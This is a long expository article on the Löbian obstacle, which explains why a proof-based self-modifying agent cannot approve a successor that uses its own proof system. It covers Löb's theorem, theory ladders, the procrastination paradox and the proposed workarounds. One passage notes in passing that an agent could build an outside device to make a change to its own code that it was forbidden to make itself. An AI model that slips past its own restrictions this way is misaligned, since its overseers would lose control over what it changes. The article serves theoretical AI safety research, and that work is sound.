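# The Löbian obstacle: why a proof-based agent cannot trust a successor that reasons as it does

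## What did Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ask an agent to prove about its successor?

The Löbian obstacle is a problem in the theory of self-modifying artificial intelligence. It concerns an agent that acts only on mathematical proof and has to decide whether to build another agent, or to rewrite itself, without putting its goal at risk. Such an agent cannot approve a successor that relies on the same proof system, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in a 2013 draft paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the safety of advanced AI, and Herreshoff worked at Google. They treated self-modification as a special case of building a successor, in which the agent builds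 the successor on its own hardware and then hands control to it.

### Origins

In 2011 Yudkowsky gave a talk on open problems in "Friendly AI", meaning AI that reliably pursues goals good for people. Benja Fallenstein's *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012) restates the talk's opening question as how, given Löb's theorem, an AI could replace itself with a better maximizer of expected utility that believes as much mathematics as the original. Luke Muehlhauser's early list of open problems, *So You Want to Save the World*, describes the challenge more broadly. According to Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky argued that existing decision theories have trouble with Löb's theorem when an agent considers changing how it makes decisions, and that the field needs a new decision theory.

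Fallenstein reduced the question to a game. A player starts with one point. Each round, an opponent presents a computer program, and the player can stop and keep the winnings, double the score and continue, or self-destruct and lose everything. After the first round, the program accepted in the previous round moves in place of the player. The opponent will cause a self-destruction if any choice of programs allows it. So the player should accept only a program that never self-destructs and that accepts only programs that never self-destruct, and so on. Fallenstein deliberately left out the other half of Yudkowsky's question, how to compare expected values before and after a rewrite.

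Yudkowsky and Herreshoff refined their work at two MIRI workshops. MIRI (2013) lists only two other participants at the first, held from 11 to 18 November 2012: Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley and Mihály Bárász of Google. The group spent most of that week on probabilistic logic. The results suggested that a similar probabilistic approach might work around Löb's theorem, but the group had not explored that idea by March 2013. The second workshop ran from 3 to 24 April 2013, with eight more people for the first nine days. MIRI's *Research Workshops* records that participants improved a method of Fallenstein's for tackling the obstacle. Yudkowsky had posted an early draft of about 20,000 words by the first week of June, and a later version is dated 7 October 2013.

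### Why proofs, and what the authors disclaimed

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), the post that announced the draft, Yudkowsky gave his reason for modeling the agent as a theorem prover. An AI that rewrites itself many times risks a bad rewrite each time. If each of a thousand rewrites carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the chance of surviving them all is only about 37%. Testing each rewrite on sample problems and averaging the scores leaves a risk of that kind at every step. Proof avoids this because if the axioms are true, so is everything that follows from them, however long the chain. Yudkowsky also expected the early rewrites to happen inside a computer chip, an environment deterministic enough for proof to apply. Much of the risk therefore shifts to the axioms, including whatever they assume about the chip.

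Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not say that the Löbian difficulty will prevent anyone from building AI, or that real agents would be theorem provers. They added that any limit of this sort applies equally to humans, so their result does not support the view that Gödel's theorems put human minds above machines. In the announcement, Yudkowsky called the paper's content "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He defended it with an analogy to chess. He said that a program that would play perfectly given infinite computing power is a long way from Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but that someone who cannot describe even that program is confused about chess and has no hope of building one that works with finite computing power. He granted that the analogy might fail for self-modifying AI.

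One commenter objected that a self-improving AI could resemble the Chinese economy, or a chess program that tunes its own weights, and that with so many candidate models, work on any one of them has only a tiny chance of mattering. Yudkowsky replied that a first formalization gives people something definite to criticize, and that a list of five key properties missing from the design would already count as progress. This is a fair account of how a field gets started, but it doesn't answer the commenter's claim about the odds.

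### Provable, consistent, sound

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms together with rules of proof. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms govern zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. A proof in a theory T is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule, so a simple program can check it. The notation T ⊢ φ means that T proves the statement φ.

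Kurt Gödel discovered that arithmetic can describe its own proofs. A proof is a string of symbols, and any string can be coded as a number, so checking a proof becomes a calculation. For every φ, the arithmetical statement □φ means "some number codes a proof of φ in T". If T proves φ, then T also proves □φ, since it can carry out the check, but the difficulty is in going from □φ to φ.

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if all its theorems are true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Soundness implies consistency, but a consistent theory can be unsound. One example is PA with the added axiom "PA proves a contradiction". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so adding this axiom creates no contradiction. The enlarged theory is consistent but unsound, because PA does not in fact prove a contradiction.

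A theory can assert the existence of a proof that doesn't exist and still be consistent, because the axioms of PA fit more than one structure. They hold of the ordinary numbers, and also of larger structures, called nonstandard models, which contain all the ordinary numbers plus extra "numbers" greater than every one of them. In some of these models, an extra number passes the arithmetical test for coding a proof of a contradiction. It doesn't code a real proof, since a real proof is a finite list and has an ordinary number as its code.

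This has practical consequences for an agent. Suppose an agent reasons in the enlarged theory, and its goal is for a search for a contradiction in PA to finish. It can prove that the search will finish, so it will start the search, which will run forever.

### The parent and the successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the parent A1 and the successor A0, so that the numbers count down towards the last agent in the line. In the simplest version both agents reason in the same theory T about a deterministic environment that they know completely. They share a goal G, which any outcome either meets or fails to meet. Write Do(b) for "A0 carries out action b". The criterion of action for A0 is then:

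A0 carries out b only if T ⊢ Do(b) → G.

The parent cannot hold the act of building A0 to quite this standard. A0 might search for a proof, find none and do nothing, in which case G does not come about. The authors therefore introduced a null outcome, ∅, in which nothing of importance changes. It is worse than G but harmless. The parent's criterion becomes:

A1 builds A0 only if T ⊢ Build(A0) → (G or ∅).

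If A0 may also build agents, it needs the same latitude, and the general model includes "G or ∅" in every agent's criterion.

Inside each agent there is a division of labour. One part, the suggester, proposes an action along with a proof that the action meets the criterion. Another part, the verifier, checks the proof line by line and lets the action through only if every line holds. Nobody has to trust the suggester. It can be a vast and opaque search program, and the parent can leave it unexamined, because the parent's argument rests on the verifier alone. The worst a faulty suggester can do is to withhold a good proof, after which A0 does nothing and the outcome is ∅. (This relies on the fact that in logic new information never undoes a valid proof. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the split fails for agents that maximize expected utility, since new information can overturn a judgement of probability.)

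### Two registers

In the paper's worked example, two memory registers both contain 0, and the task is to set them to two numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12. Success (G) is worth $20, leaving the registers alone (∅) is worth $0, and any wrong pair costs $1000. The answer is 2 and 6, but suppose that A1 has not worked it out and is considering whether to build A0 to do the job.

A1 has A0's code, and T is strong enough to reason about what programs do. From the code A1 can prove that if the verifier accepts nothing, the registers stay at 0 and the result is $0. It can also prove that A0 writes a pair (x, y) only after the verifier has accepted a proof that writing this pair earns $20. In symbols, for every pair:

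Do(x, y) → □(Do(x, y) → $20).

What A1 needs, in order to exclude the loss of $1000, is the same statement with the box gone:

Do(x, y) → $20.

Getting from one line to the other takes a principle of the form "if T proves that writing this pair earns $20, then writing it does earn $20". A1 may act only on what T proves, so it needs T to prove this principle, which is a claim about T itself. A human reader could easily miss this step, because A0's proofs are as good as A1's. Reading A0's code more closely won't supply the principle, because the code determines which proofs the verifier accepts, not whether their conclusions are true.

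With registers, the consistency of T would be enough to close the gap. If A0 had written 3 and 5 on the basis of a proof, T would contain that proof, a record of A0 writing the pair, and a routine calculation that the result is a loss of $1000, and these together would be contradictory. Consistency is not enough when the goal is for some process to eventually finish, as with the endless search, because a consistent theory can prove that the process finishes when it never does. In general, A1 needs the soundness schema for T, which consists of the statements "if φ is provable in T, then φ", one for each formula φ. A parent that can prove this schema for its successor's theory is said to trust it. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* similarly describes trust as the ability to prove formally that whatever later agents conclude will be true.

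### Three requirements

A1 could avoid all this by solving the equations, seeing that A0 will write 2 and 6, and checking that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12. It would then not need to trust A0's proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rule out this approach with what they call the Vingean principle, or Vinge's principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Under this principle, a parent must be able to approve a successor without knowing its exact actions in advance. They give the example of Deep Blue, whose programmers could not have predicted its moves against Kasparov without being able to play at that level themselves. The programmers could still be confident that the moves would tend towards a win, because they knew how the machine selected them. A 2015 MIRI report named this kind of reasoning "Vingean reflection".

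Yudkowsky formalized the principle at the April 2013 workshop and explained it in the discussion under Fallenstein's post. The parent may prove statements about all the actions open to the successor, but its argument may not single out any particular action or sensor reading of the successor. A parent that goes through cases one at a time has to cover every combination of the successor's sensor readings, its actions and the states of the world, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional bit. A parent able to check a trillion cases could therefore vouch only for a successor whose sensors, actions and surroundings total about 40 bits. Such successors would be far smaller than their parents, whereas the point of self-improvement is to build something with more memory and faster processors.

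The tiling principle is that an agent's design should allow it to approve an indefinite series of successors with the same design, the way one tile shape covers a floor. Most useful modifications leave most of an agent unchanged, so a design that rejects its own near-copies is of little use for self-improvement. The term is no longer limited to agents that rely on proofs. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport say that a property tiles when agents maintain it over time.

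Tiling alone is fairly easy if the agent may treat itself as special. A program can contain a description of its own source code (quining) and accept any program it can prove equivalent to itself. Wei Dai, an independent researcher, found a version that does well in Fallenstein's game and also accepts a range of variants. Alternatively, an agent can follow a two-part rule that its outward actions must provably achieve G and any changes to itself must provably leave an agent that follows the same rule. Neither method requires A1 to prove that T is sound.

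Yudkowsky objected that every version of quining he and Herreshoff had considered treated "modify self" and "do something in environment" differently. An agent that assembled a copy of itself from transistors on a workbench would have to judge the copy by the ordinary rule, and the difficulty would return. An agent could also exploit the boundary by building an outside device to make a change to its code that it was forbidden to make itself. These problems motivate the naturalistic principle, under which an agent counts as part of its environment and judges building an agent by its consequences, like any other action. Fallenstein and Nate Soares took the same view in a follow-up paper. In their abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), they write that an agent that belongs to its environment is a better fit for the real world, but that one which sees its own future versions as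 ordinary parts of that environment may run into problems of self-reference.

These requirements do not allow A1 to work out what A0 will do or to give A0 special treatment for being a copy. A1 must prove, using only T, that T's theorems about A0's actions are true.

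## Why can an agent not approve a successor that uses the same proof system?

Löb's theorem limits what T can prove about the truth of its own theorems. For any T at least as strong as PA and any statement φ, if T proves □φ → φ ("if φ is provable in T, then φ"), then T proves φ. T can therefore prove this conditional only when it can also prove φ outright, which makes the conditional unnecessary.

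Löb's theorem grew out of a question that the logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel had constructed a statement equivalent to its own unprovability, and no consistent theory can prove it. Henkin asked about a statement H equivalent to its own provability. Gödel's incompleteness theorems inspired the question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. Löb showed that T proves H. Since H and □H are equivalent, T proves □H → H, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves H.

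### The proof

The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* derives the theorem from three facts about □:

- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ, and T is strong enough to establish this.
- T proves □φ → □□φ. This is the first fact again, now as a theorem of T itself. Checking it in full takes about a dozen pages.

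The proof also needs a statement that refers to itself. Gödel's method of coding statements as numbers makes it possible to construct, for any φ, a statement L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → φ), by the construction of L.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), from line 1 by the first fact.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 2 by the second fact.
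4. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 3 by the second fact.
5. □L → □□L, by the third fact.
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ, by assumption.
8. □L → φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. L, from line 8, because L is equivalent to line 8.
10. □L, from line 9 by the first fact.
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

The first six lines hold for any φ, and the assumption is used only at line 7. The same textbook compares the argument to a mock proof that Santa Claus is real, which uses a sentence S, "if S is true, Santa is real". Suppose S is true. Then its condition is met, so Santa is real. This reasoning shows that if S is true, Santa is real, which is S itself. So S is true, and Santa is real. In ordinary language this is a paradox, and one can blame the word "true". Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable", which arithmetic can define, so its conclusion is a theorem.

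Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows by letting φ be a contradiction, written ⊥. The statement □⊥ → ⊥ amounts to "T does not prove a contradiction", which is the consistency of T. If T proves it, then by Löb's theorem T proves ⊥. So a theory of this strength that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. (Such a proof would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.)

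### The missing step

In the register task, A1 knew from A0's code that A0 writes a pair only if T proves that writing it earns $20. To remove the box it needs, for every pair:

□(Do(x, y) → $20) → (Do(x, y) → $20).

By Löb's theorem, T proves this line for the pair 3 and 5 only if T proves Do(3, 5) → $20. That proof can be harmless. If A1 works out that A0 will write 2 and 6, then Do(3, 5) is false, and a conditional with a false first half is true. But Vinge's principle rules out working out A0's moves in advance, so A1 has to argue from the verifier alone. Its argument must hold for any suggester A0 might contain, including one that searches for a proof of Do(3, 5) → $20 and submits it. If T could prove its own soundness schema, that proof would exist, the verifier would accept it, and A0 would write 3 and 5 and lose $1000.

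Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), reached the same point with an agent that compares expected utilities. Their agent has a fallback, such as doing nothing, and departs from it only if it proves that another action has at least as high an expected utility. To approve a similar successor, the parent must show that the successor's fallback is at least as good as its own, and that the successor never does worse than that fallback. Because the successor departs from its fallback only on a proof, the second step requires the soundness schema for the successor's theory. If both agents use the same theory, Löb's theorem implies that the theory must already prove the absurd claim that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, which would make the fallback the worst of all policies.

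A1 can still use a proof that A0 shows it. A1 can check the proof line by line, and it then has a proof of φ in T, with no box to remove. For a proof it has not seen, A1 knows only □φ, "some number codes a proof of φ", and T cannot rule out that the number is one of the extra ones in a nonstandard model, which code no real proof. A1 could insist on seeing every proof before A0 acts, but then A0 could only suggest actions, and A1 would have to keep up with it for as long as A0 ran.

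### A stronger theory for each parent

People who accept T as sound can say so because they can reason outside T. Gödel made a similar point in a 1951 lecture, arguing that anyone who sees that a set of axioms is correct also sees that it is consistent, and so has an insight that cannot be derived from those axioms. An obvious remedy is to add this insight to the parent's axioms.

Fallenstein and Soares start with T0, which is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T1 is ZFC plus the soundness schema for ZFC, T2 is T1 plus the soundness schema for T1, and so on. All of these theories are consistent if there exists a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite set so large that ZFC cannot prove there is one. A parent that reasons in T7 can approve a successor that reasons in T6, which can approve one that reasons in T5. After seven rewrites, the agent reasons in ZFC and cannot justify another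 rewrite in this way.

An agent that starts at an infinite level can still make only finitely many rewrites. Let Tω combine the axioms of T0, T1, T2 and so on. An agent that reasons in Tω can trust each numbered theory but not Tω itself, so its first successor must use some particular Tn. If it chooses n to be a million, a million rewrites remain. Logicians can continue the numbering to ω + 1, ω + 2, ω + ω and beyond by using the ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. But every decreasing sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps, so the rewrites still run out.

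A trillion rewrites might be plenty in practice. A more serious problem is that every successor can prove less mathematics than its parent. Goodstein sequences give an example from ordinary arithmetic. Each sequence starts with a number written in powers of 2, with any exponents also in powers of 2, so 4 becomes 2². Replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives 3³ − 1 = 26. Writing 26 in powers of 3 in the same way, replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1 gives 41. The next terms are 60 and 83. If the starting number is 3, the sequence is just 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence from 4 also reaches 0, but the number of steps has more than 120 million digits.

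Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove this. PA does prove it for each particular starting number, and even proves the statement "for every number m, PA proves that the sequence from m reaches 0". But PA cannot infer from this that the sequence from m reaches 0 for every m. The soundness schema for PA allows that inference, since it covers formulas with a variable such as m, so PA plus the schema proves Goodstein's theorem. A parent that reasons in PA plus this schema can therefore approve a program whose safety depends on every Goodstein sequence ending, while the successor it trusts, which reasons in PA alone, cannot.

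A ladder that starts from ZFC keeps this theorem, because ZFC is strong enough to prove it, but loses others. T1 proves that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC does not prove, and each later theory likewise proves the consistency of the one below it. An agent would therefore be able to prove fewer theorems after each rewrite, even if its hardware and search methods improved.

### The procrastination paradox

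The opposite approach is to give the agent the trust it lacks. With the same self-reference as in Löb's proof, one can construct a theory that extends ZFC and includes its own soundness schema among its axioms. By Gödel's second theorem this theory is inconsistent, so an agent that used it could prove any action acceptable. Fallenstein and Soares use an example they call the procrastination paradox to argue that an agent that trusted its later selves in a less formal way could also be unsafe.

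An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same code. It reasons, "If I wait, then at the next step I will either press the button or have found a good argument that it will get pressed later even if I wait again. Either way the button gets pressed, so I may wait." The same reasoning is available at every step, so the agent keeps waiting and never presses the button.

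The formal version takes only a few definitions. Pressing has utility 1, and it is the fallback. Waiting has whatever utility the agent, unchanged, will obtain from the next step on. The verifier permits waiting only if the suggester supplies a proof that waiting is worth at least as much as pressing, which means at least 1. With the soundness schema as an axiom, that proof is easy to construct:

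1. If the suggester produces no valid proof at the next step, the agent falls back on pressing and obtains 1.
2. If it does produce one, then the theory proves that waiting at that step is worth at least 1. By the axiom, whatever the theory proves is true, so waiting at that step is worth at least 1.
3. In both cases the agent obtains at least 1 from the next step on, so waiting now is worth at least 1.

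If the agent reasons in plain ZFC, the second line fails. ZFC does not prove its own soundness schema, so the suggester has no proof to offer and the agent presses the button by default. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. The same inability to prove soundness blocks both an obviously safe rewrite and an endless delay. Any proposed way around the obstacle must also avoid the paradox, and by 2014 two separate attempts, one of them based on probabilities, had already failed to do so.

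How much the paradox matters is debatable. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* recasts the button problem without proofs, and one commenter on that post traces the error to an induction with no base case. Each agent shows that the button gets pressed if a later agent is right, but no agent is right for an independent reason. Somebody presses the button if the universe is finite, or if the first agent builds in a rule that every line of successors must end. Another commenter finds it hard to take infinite buck-passing seriously because it seems unlikely to happen in reality. The best answer this commenter can offer to this doubt is that a person sees at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it, so a formal system that misses this fails to capture how people reason about such cases.

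The thread also mentions discounting, which would make events far enough in the future add almost nothing to the total. The agent would then no longer rate waiting forever as highly as pressing. But its values would be questionable, because it would have to regard a flourishing civilization that ends after some very long time as almost as good as one that never ends.

These replies weaken the button story more than they weaken the problem behind it. A theory that contains its own soundness schema is inconsistent even if the universe is finite, and whatever the discount rate. Requiring every line of successors to end also brings back the ladder's limitation, which is that the agent knows from the start that it will eventually run out of rewrites.

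### The Gödel machine

The best-known earlier design for a self-rewriting agent was computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. It searches for proofs while it runs and rewrites itself only when it has proved that the rewrite is better than continuing unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares recast it as an agent with a suggester and a verifier, whose fallback is to become another agent of the same kind. Doing nothing counts as a rewrite into an identical machine.

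Such a machine faces the obstacle when a successor checks proofs in the same theory. The machine cannot prove that theory consistent, so it cannot show that the successor's verifier will exclude bad actions. It could limit itself to successors with weaker theories, but that has the drawback already described.

A second difficulty is that, to approve a rewrite, the machine must prove that rewriting is better than staying as it is, which requires some knowledge of how well it would do unchanged. The machine cannot prove that its theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the verifier might accept anything the suggester offered, including, by luck, the best possible policy. The machine therefore cannot prove that any action is strictly better than leaving itself alone unless it works out in detail what it would go on to do. Without that proof, it rejects the rewrite even if the rewrite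 would be an improvement.

The argument uses Fallenstein and Soares's simplified model of Schmidhuber's machine. They acknowledge that the original is somewhat more realistic and does not divide time into large steps. But the first difficulty does not depend on those steps, because it arises for any agent that must prove its own proof system reliable.

### Separate rules for internal changes

The two-part rule that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered avoids all of this. It sorts actions into external ones, such as writing to the registers, and internal ones, which change the agent's code. Write ψ(b) for "action b satisfies the rule". Then:

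- If b is external, ψ(b) means Do(b) → G.
- If b is internal, ψ(b) means that once the agent has carried out b, it will take an action b′ only if □ψ(b′).

An agent may act only on a proof of ψ(b). To approve a rewrite, it has to prove that its future self will take only actions for which T proves ψ. It can read this off the new verifier's code, as A1 did with the registers, and it never has to remove the box. People who believe that T is sound can remove the boxes from outside, one rewrite after another, and conclude that any external action in the line achieves G. (The rule does not require that there be one. An agent could satisfy it by rewriting itself forever.)

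The separation between the two kinds of action is essential. Suppose one rule covered everything, and an action qualified if it was safe or if T proved that it qualified:

ψ(b) ↔ Safe(b) ∨ □ψ(b).

From this definition, T proves □ψ(b) → ψ(b) for every b. By Löb's theorem, T then proves ψ(b) for every b, so the agent may take any action. The formula has the same structure as Henkin's statement H, with an added safety clause that no longer rules anything out. The two-part rule avoids this circularity because its external case contains no box.

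Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rejected the two-part rule because it violates the naturalistic principle. Besides the workbench copy and the outside device, there are cases the rule does not clearly classify, such as plugging in a new processor, which begins as an act on the outside world and ends as a change to the agent. Fallenstein and Soares add that a self-improving system might spread itself over many computers, so that no single machine is the agent and there is no boundary to apply the rule to. In their model, one action specifies both what the robot's arm does and the agent's next state, and the agent judges the two together by their expected utility.

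## Can a chain of successors continue forever without losing mathematical strength?

A ladder of theories runs out of rungs, and a theory that contains its own soundness schema is inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for a design between these two, and their draft sets four tests for it:

- A parent can approve a successor, which can approve another, and so on without end, while the agents' mathematical strength never drops below a fixed level.
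- An agent that believes "for each number n, I believe φ(n)" also believes "φ(n) holds for every n".
- An agent that proves that its own code would accept φ may rely on φ without running the code.
- An agent gives a copy of its prover, running on some other machine, the same trust that it gives its own.

Because of Löb's theorem, an agent must check the proofs of a copy that reasons as it does line by line before it can use them. Weaver (2013) points out in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* that the agent has the same problem with its own code. A short argument may show that the agent could write out a proof of φ, but if that proof is too long for any computer to write, the agent still cannot use φ. A simple remedy for both cases is to let the agent do whatever φ would permit once it has proved that φ is provable.

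That rule doesn't let a theory go from proving that each case is provable to proving that all cases hold. Weaver shows that no consistent theory as strong as PA can always make this inference. Let φ(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T proves that it can prove each φ(n), because if n codes no such proof, a finite calculation confirms this, and if n does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything. If T could then infer that φ(n) holds for every n, it would prove its own consistency. So a solution can meet only a weaker form of this test.

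### Descending sequences

A descending sequence is an endless list of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each of which trusts the next. (The numbers now rise from parent to successor, so they never run out.) The obvious definition gives Tₙ the axioms of PA and, for every φ, the axiom

□ₙ₊₁φ → φ,

where □ₙ₊₁φ means "φ is provable in Tₙ₊₁". Unlike the ladder that starts from ZFC, this list has no bottom theory on which to build the others.

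Self-reference makes the definition precise, but the theories it defines are all inconsistent. *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* (Stiennon, 2013) presents a proof by Will Sawin, with contributions from Fallenstein. A list of inconsistent theories fits the definition, because if Tₙ₊₁ proves 0 = 1, then Tₙ proves that it does, and Tₙ's axiom "if Tₙ₊₁ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" yields 0 = 1. To show that no other list fits, suppose PA proves that any two lists that fit have the same theorems. The added axioms all concern provability in the next theory, so the two lists have equivalent axioms and therefore the same theorems. This argument can be carried out in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the lists have the same theorems without the supposition.

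Herreshoff avoided the collapse by making each step of trust conditional. In this version, Tₙ has the axioms of PA and, for every φ, the axiom

n is not a proof of a contradiction in ZF → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ).

For any particular n, PA can prove that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice). This removes the condition, so every Tₙ fully trusts Tₙ₊₁. But PA cannot remove the condition for all n at once, since that would amount to proving ZF consistent.

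The proof that T₀ is consistent starts inside ZF, with the assumption that ZF is inconsistent. Some smallest number n then codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. Trust in the next theory stops at Tₙ, so Tₙ has only the theorems of PA. Each of the n theories before it adds to PA only the statement that the next theory is consistent, and ZF can prove all of them consistent. ZF therefore proves that if ZF is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. Equivalently, it proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZF is consistent. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZF could check the contradiction and so prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent theory can do. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too. The consistency of the later theories follows one by one, because each theory proves that the next is consistent.

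However, every Tₙ proves the false statement that ZF is inconsistent. If the condition in Tₙ fails, then n codes a contradiction in ZF. If the condition holds, Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, so it is enough for Tₙ₊₁ to prove ZF inconsistent, and Löb's theorem, applied to the whole list of theories, shows that it does. An agent that uses these theories therefore wrongly expects its line of successors to end at the number that codes the contradiction.

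Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Fallenstein later showed that no other choice of condition would help. If a program can list the theories and each fully trusts the next, then none of them is true of the ordinary numbers, and only nonstandard models remain. The button from the procrastination paradox gives a short proof. Suppose agent n presses the button unless Tₙ proves that some later agent will press it. Tₙ can prove that either agent n + 1 presses it, or Tₙ₊₁ proves that some agent after n + 1 will. In the second case, because Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, Tₙ can conclude that some agent after n + 1 does press it. So every Tₙ proves that a later agent presses the button, which means that no agent presses it and every theory has proved something false.

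### A sound sequence with limited trust

Soundness is possible if the agents trust less. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a sequence that came out of work with Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Here Tₙ adds only one axiom to PA:

n is not a proof of a contradiction in ZFC → Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

The theories are consistent by the same kind of argument as before, so the added axiom and everything that follows from it are true.

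Tₙ can again verify the condition and prove that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. This is enough for Tₙ to trust Tₙ₊₁'s proofs of claims of the form "at every time t, a checkable property holds". Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves that the world survives every step, but the world ends at step 1,000. If the world is computable, Tₙ₊₁ can also prove by a finite calculation that it ends then, which is a contradiction. Since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, it can infer that the world survives. This trust does not extend to the goal of eventually pressing a button, because no finite calculation refutes "someone will press it one day".

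Some goals can be rewritten to fit the required form. Fallenstein and Soares extended the method to agents that maximize discounted utility. Such an agent must show that an action's total utility is at least the fallback's, which means comparing two infinite sums. The comparison is equivalent to a claim about every pair of cut-off times, one for the action and one for the fallback. The claim is that the action's utility up to its cut-off, plus the most that could be added afterwards, is at least the fallback's utility up to its own cut-off. If the steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and no step's utility exceeds 1, at most 1/8 can be added after three steps. Checking each pair takes only a finite calculation, so a parent can trust a successor's proof of the whole claim.

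Every parent still proves that its successor's theory is consistent, which the successor itself cannot prove. Fallenstein measures strength more coarsely, by a theory's proof-theoretic ordinal, which marks how far along the ordinals the theory can justify induction. This ordinal can stay the same or fall from parent to successor, but it cannot keep falling forever, so from some point on all the agents have the same one. Fallenstein conjectured that it equals PA's ordinal throughout the chain, but had not had time to check.

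By that measure, the sequence passes the test of endless trust at a fixed strength, for goals of the right form. It does badly on the tests about an agent's own code and copies of its prover, because Tₙ proves the consistency of Tₙ₊₁ but not its own. An agent would have to weaken an exact copy of its prover slightly before relying on it. PA still cannot prove that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent, even though each one does.

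### How much trust an endless line can carry

Logicians had studied such sequences for reasons unrelated to AI. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) describes a construction that Albert Visser published in 1988. Its theories are consistent, each proves the soundness schema for the next, and the trust stops at the first proof of a contradiction in ZF, much as in Herreshoff's version. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay had also shown that a program can list sound theories, each of which proves that the next is consistent.

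Łełyk and Walsh ask what happens when each theory must prove more than the plain consistency of the next. They call a theory n-consistent if it is consistent with every true statement that has n alternating layers of "for every" and "there is", beginning with "for every". This is equivalent to soundness for statements with n + 1 such layers. When n is 0, plain consistency is equivalent to soundness for statements of the form "for every t, a checkable property holds", which is the kind of trust used in Fallenstein's sound sequence. Łełyk and Walsh do not discuss agents or MIRI's work, but this connection follows directly from their definitions.

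A program can also list 1-consistent theories, each of which proves the 1-consistency of the next. Such a proof justifies trusting the next theory on claims such as "every request eventually gets an answer", so there is room to go beyond the 2013 sequence. Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh had proved that no program can produce such a list for 2-consistency. The button argument leads to the same limit, because "some later agent presses" means that there is an agent for which every candidate proof fails, and trusting statements of that form requires exactly 2-consistency.

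Łełyk and Walsh show that sequences exist for every n if their definitions can be complicated enough. But a parent would then vouch for its successor's theory under a description it cannot compute, and it might be unable to tell that the description matches the axioms in the successor's code.

### Safe for κ steps

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft also presents, keeps one theory for the whole line. It adds to the language of PA a constant, κ (kappa), that stands for an unspecified number. The theory, Tκ, has the axioms of PA and, for every formula φ(κ), the axiom

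if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

We can show by induction that these axioms are true whatever ordinary number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 fails and the new axioms hold trivially. Suppose that all the axioms are true when κ is n. Then all the theorems are true when κ is n, so if Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(n) is true. This is what the new axiom for φ requires when κ is n + 1.

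An agent in this scheme takes an action only if Tκ proves that the action is safe for κ steps. Suppose κ = 3 and a parent is considering spending one step to build a successor with the same theory and rule. The parent can verify directly that the building step is safe. After that, the successor either does nothing, which is safe, or takes an action that Tκ proves safe for κ steps. By the axiom, this proof implies that the action is in fact safe for κ − 1 = 2 steps. Adding the building step makes three, so building the successor is safe for κ steps.

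The parent's proof works for any κ above 0, not just 3, and if κ is 0 there is nothing to prove. The successor can use the same argument for a successor of its own, so the chain can continue forever in a single theory. An outside observer who accepts the induction can also conclude that the actions are safe forever, because "safe for κ steps" holds for every κ.

The scheme also avoids the procrastination paradox if the goal is to press the button within κ steps. When κ is 0, waiting fails, so Tκ cannot prove that waiting is acceptable, and the agent presses. But the agent also cannot prove that it will finish a ten-step job within κ steps, because this is false when κ is 5. The scheme therefore suits goals of keeping something safe better than goals of finishing a task.

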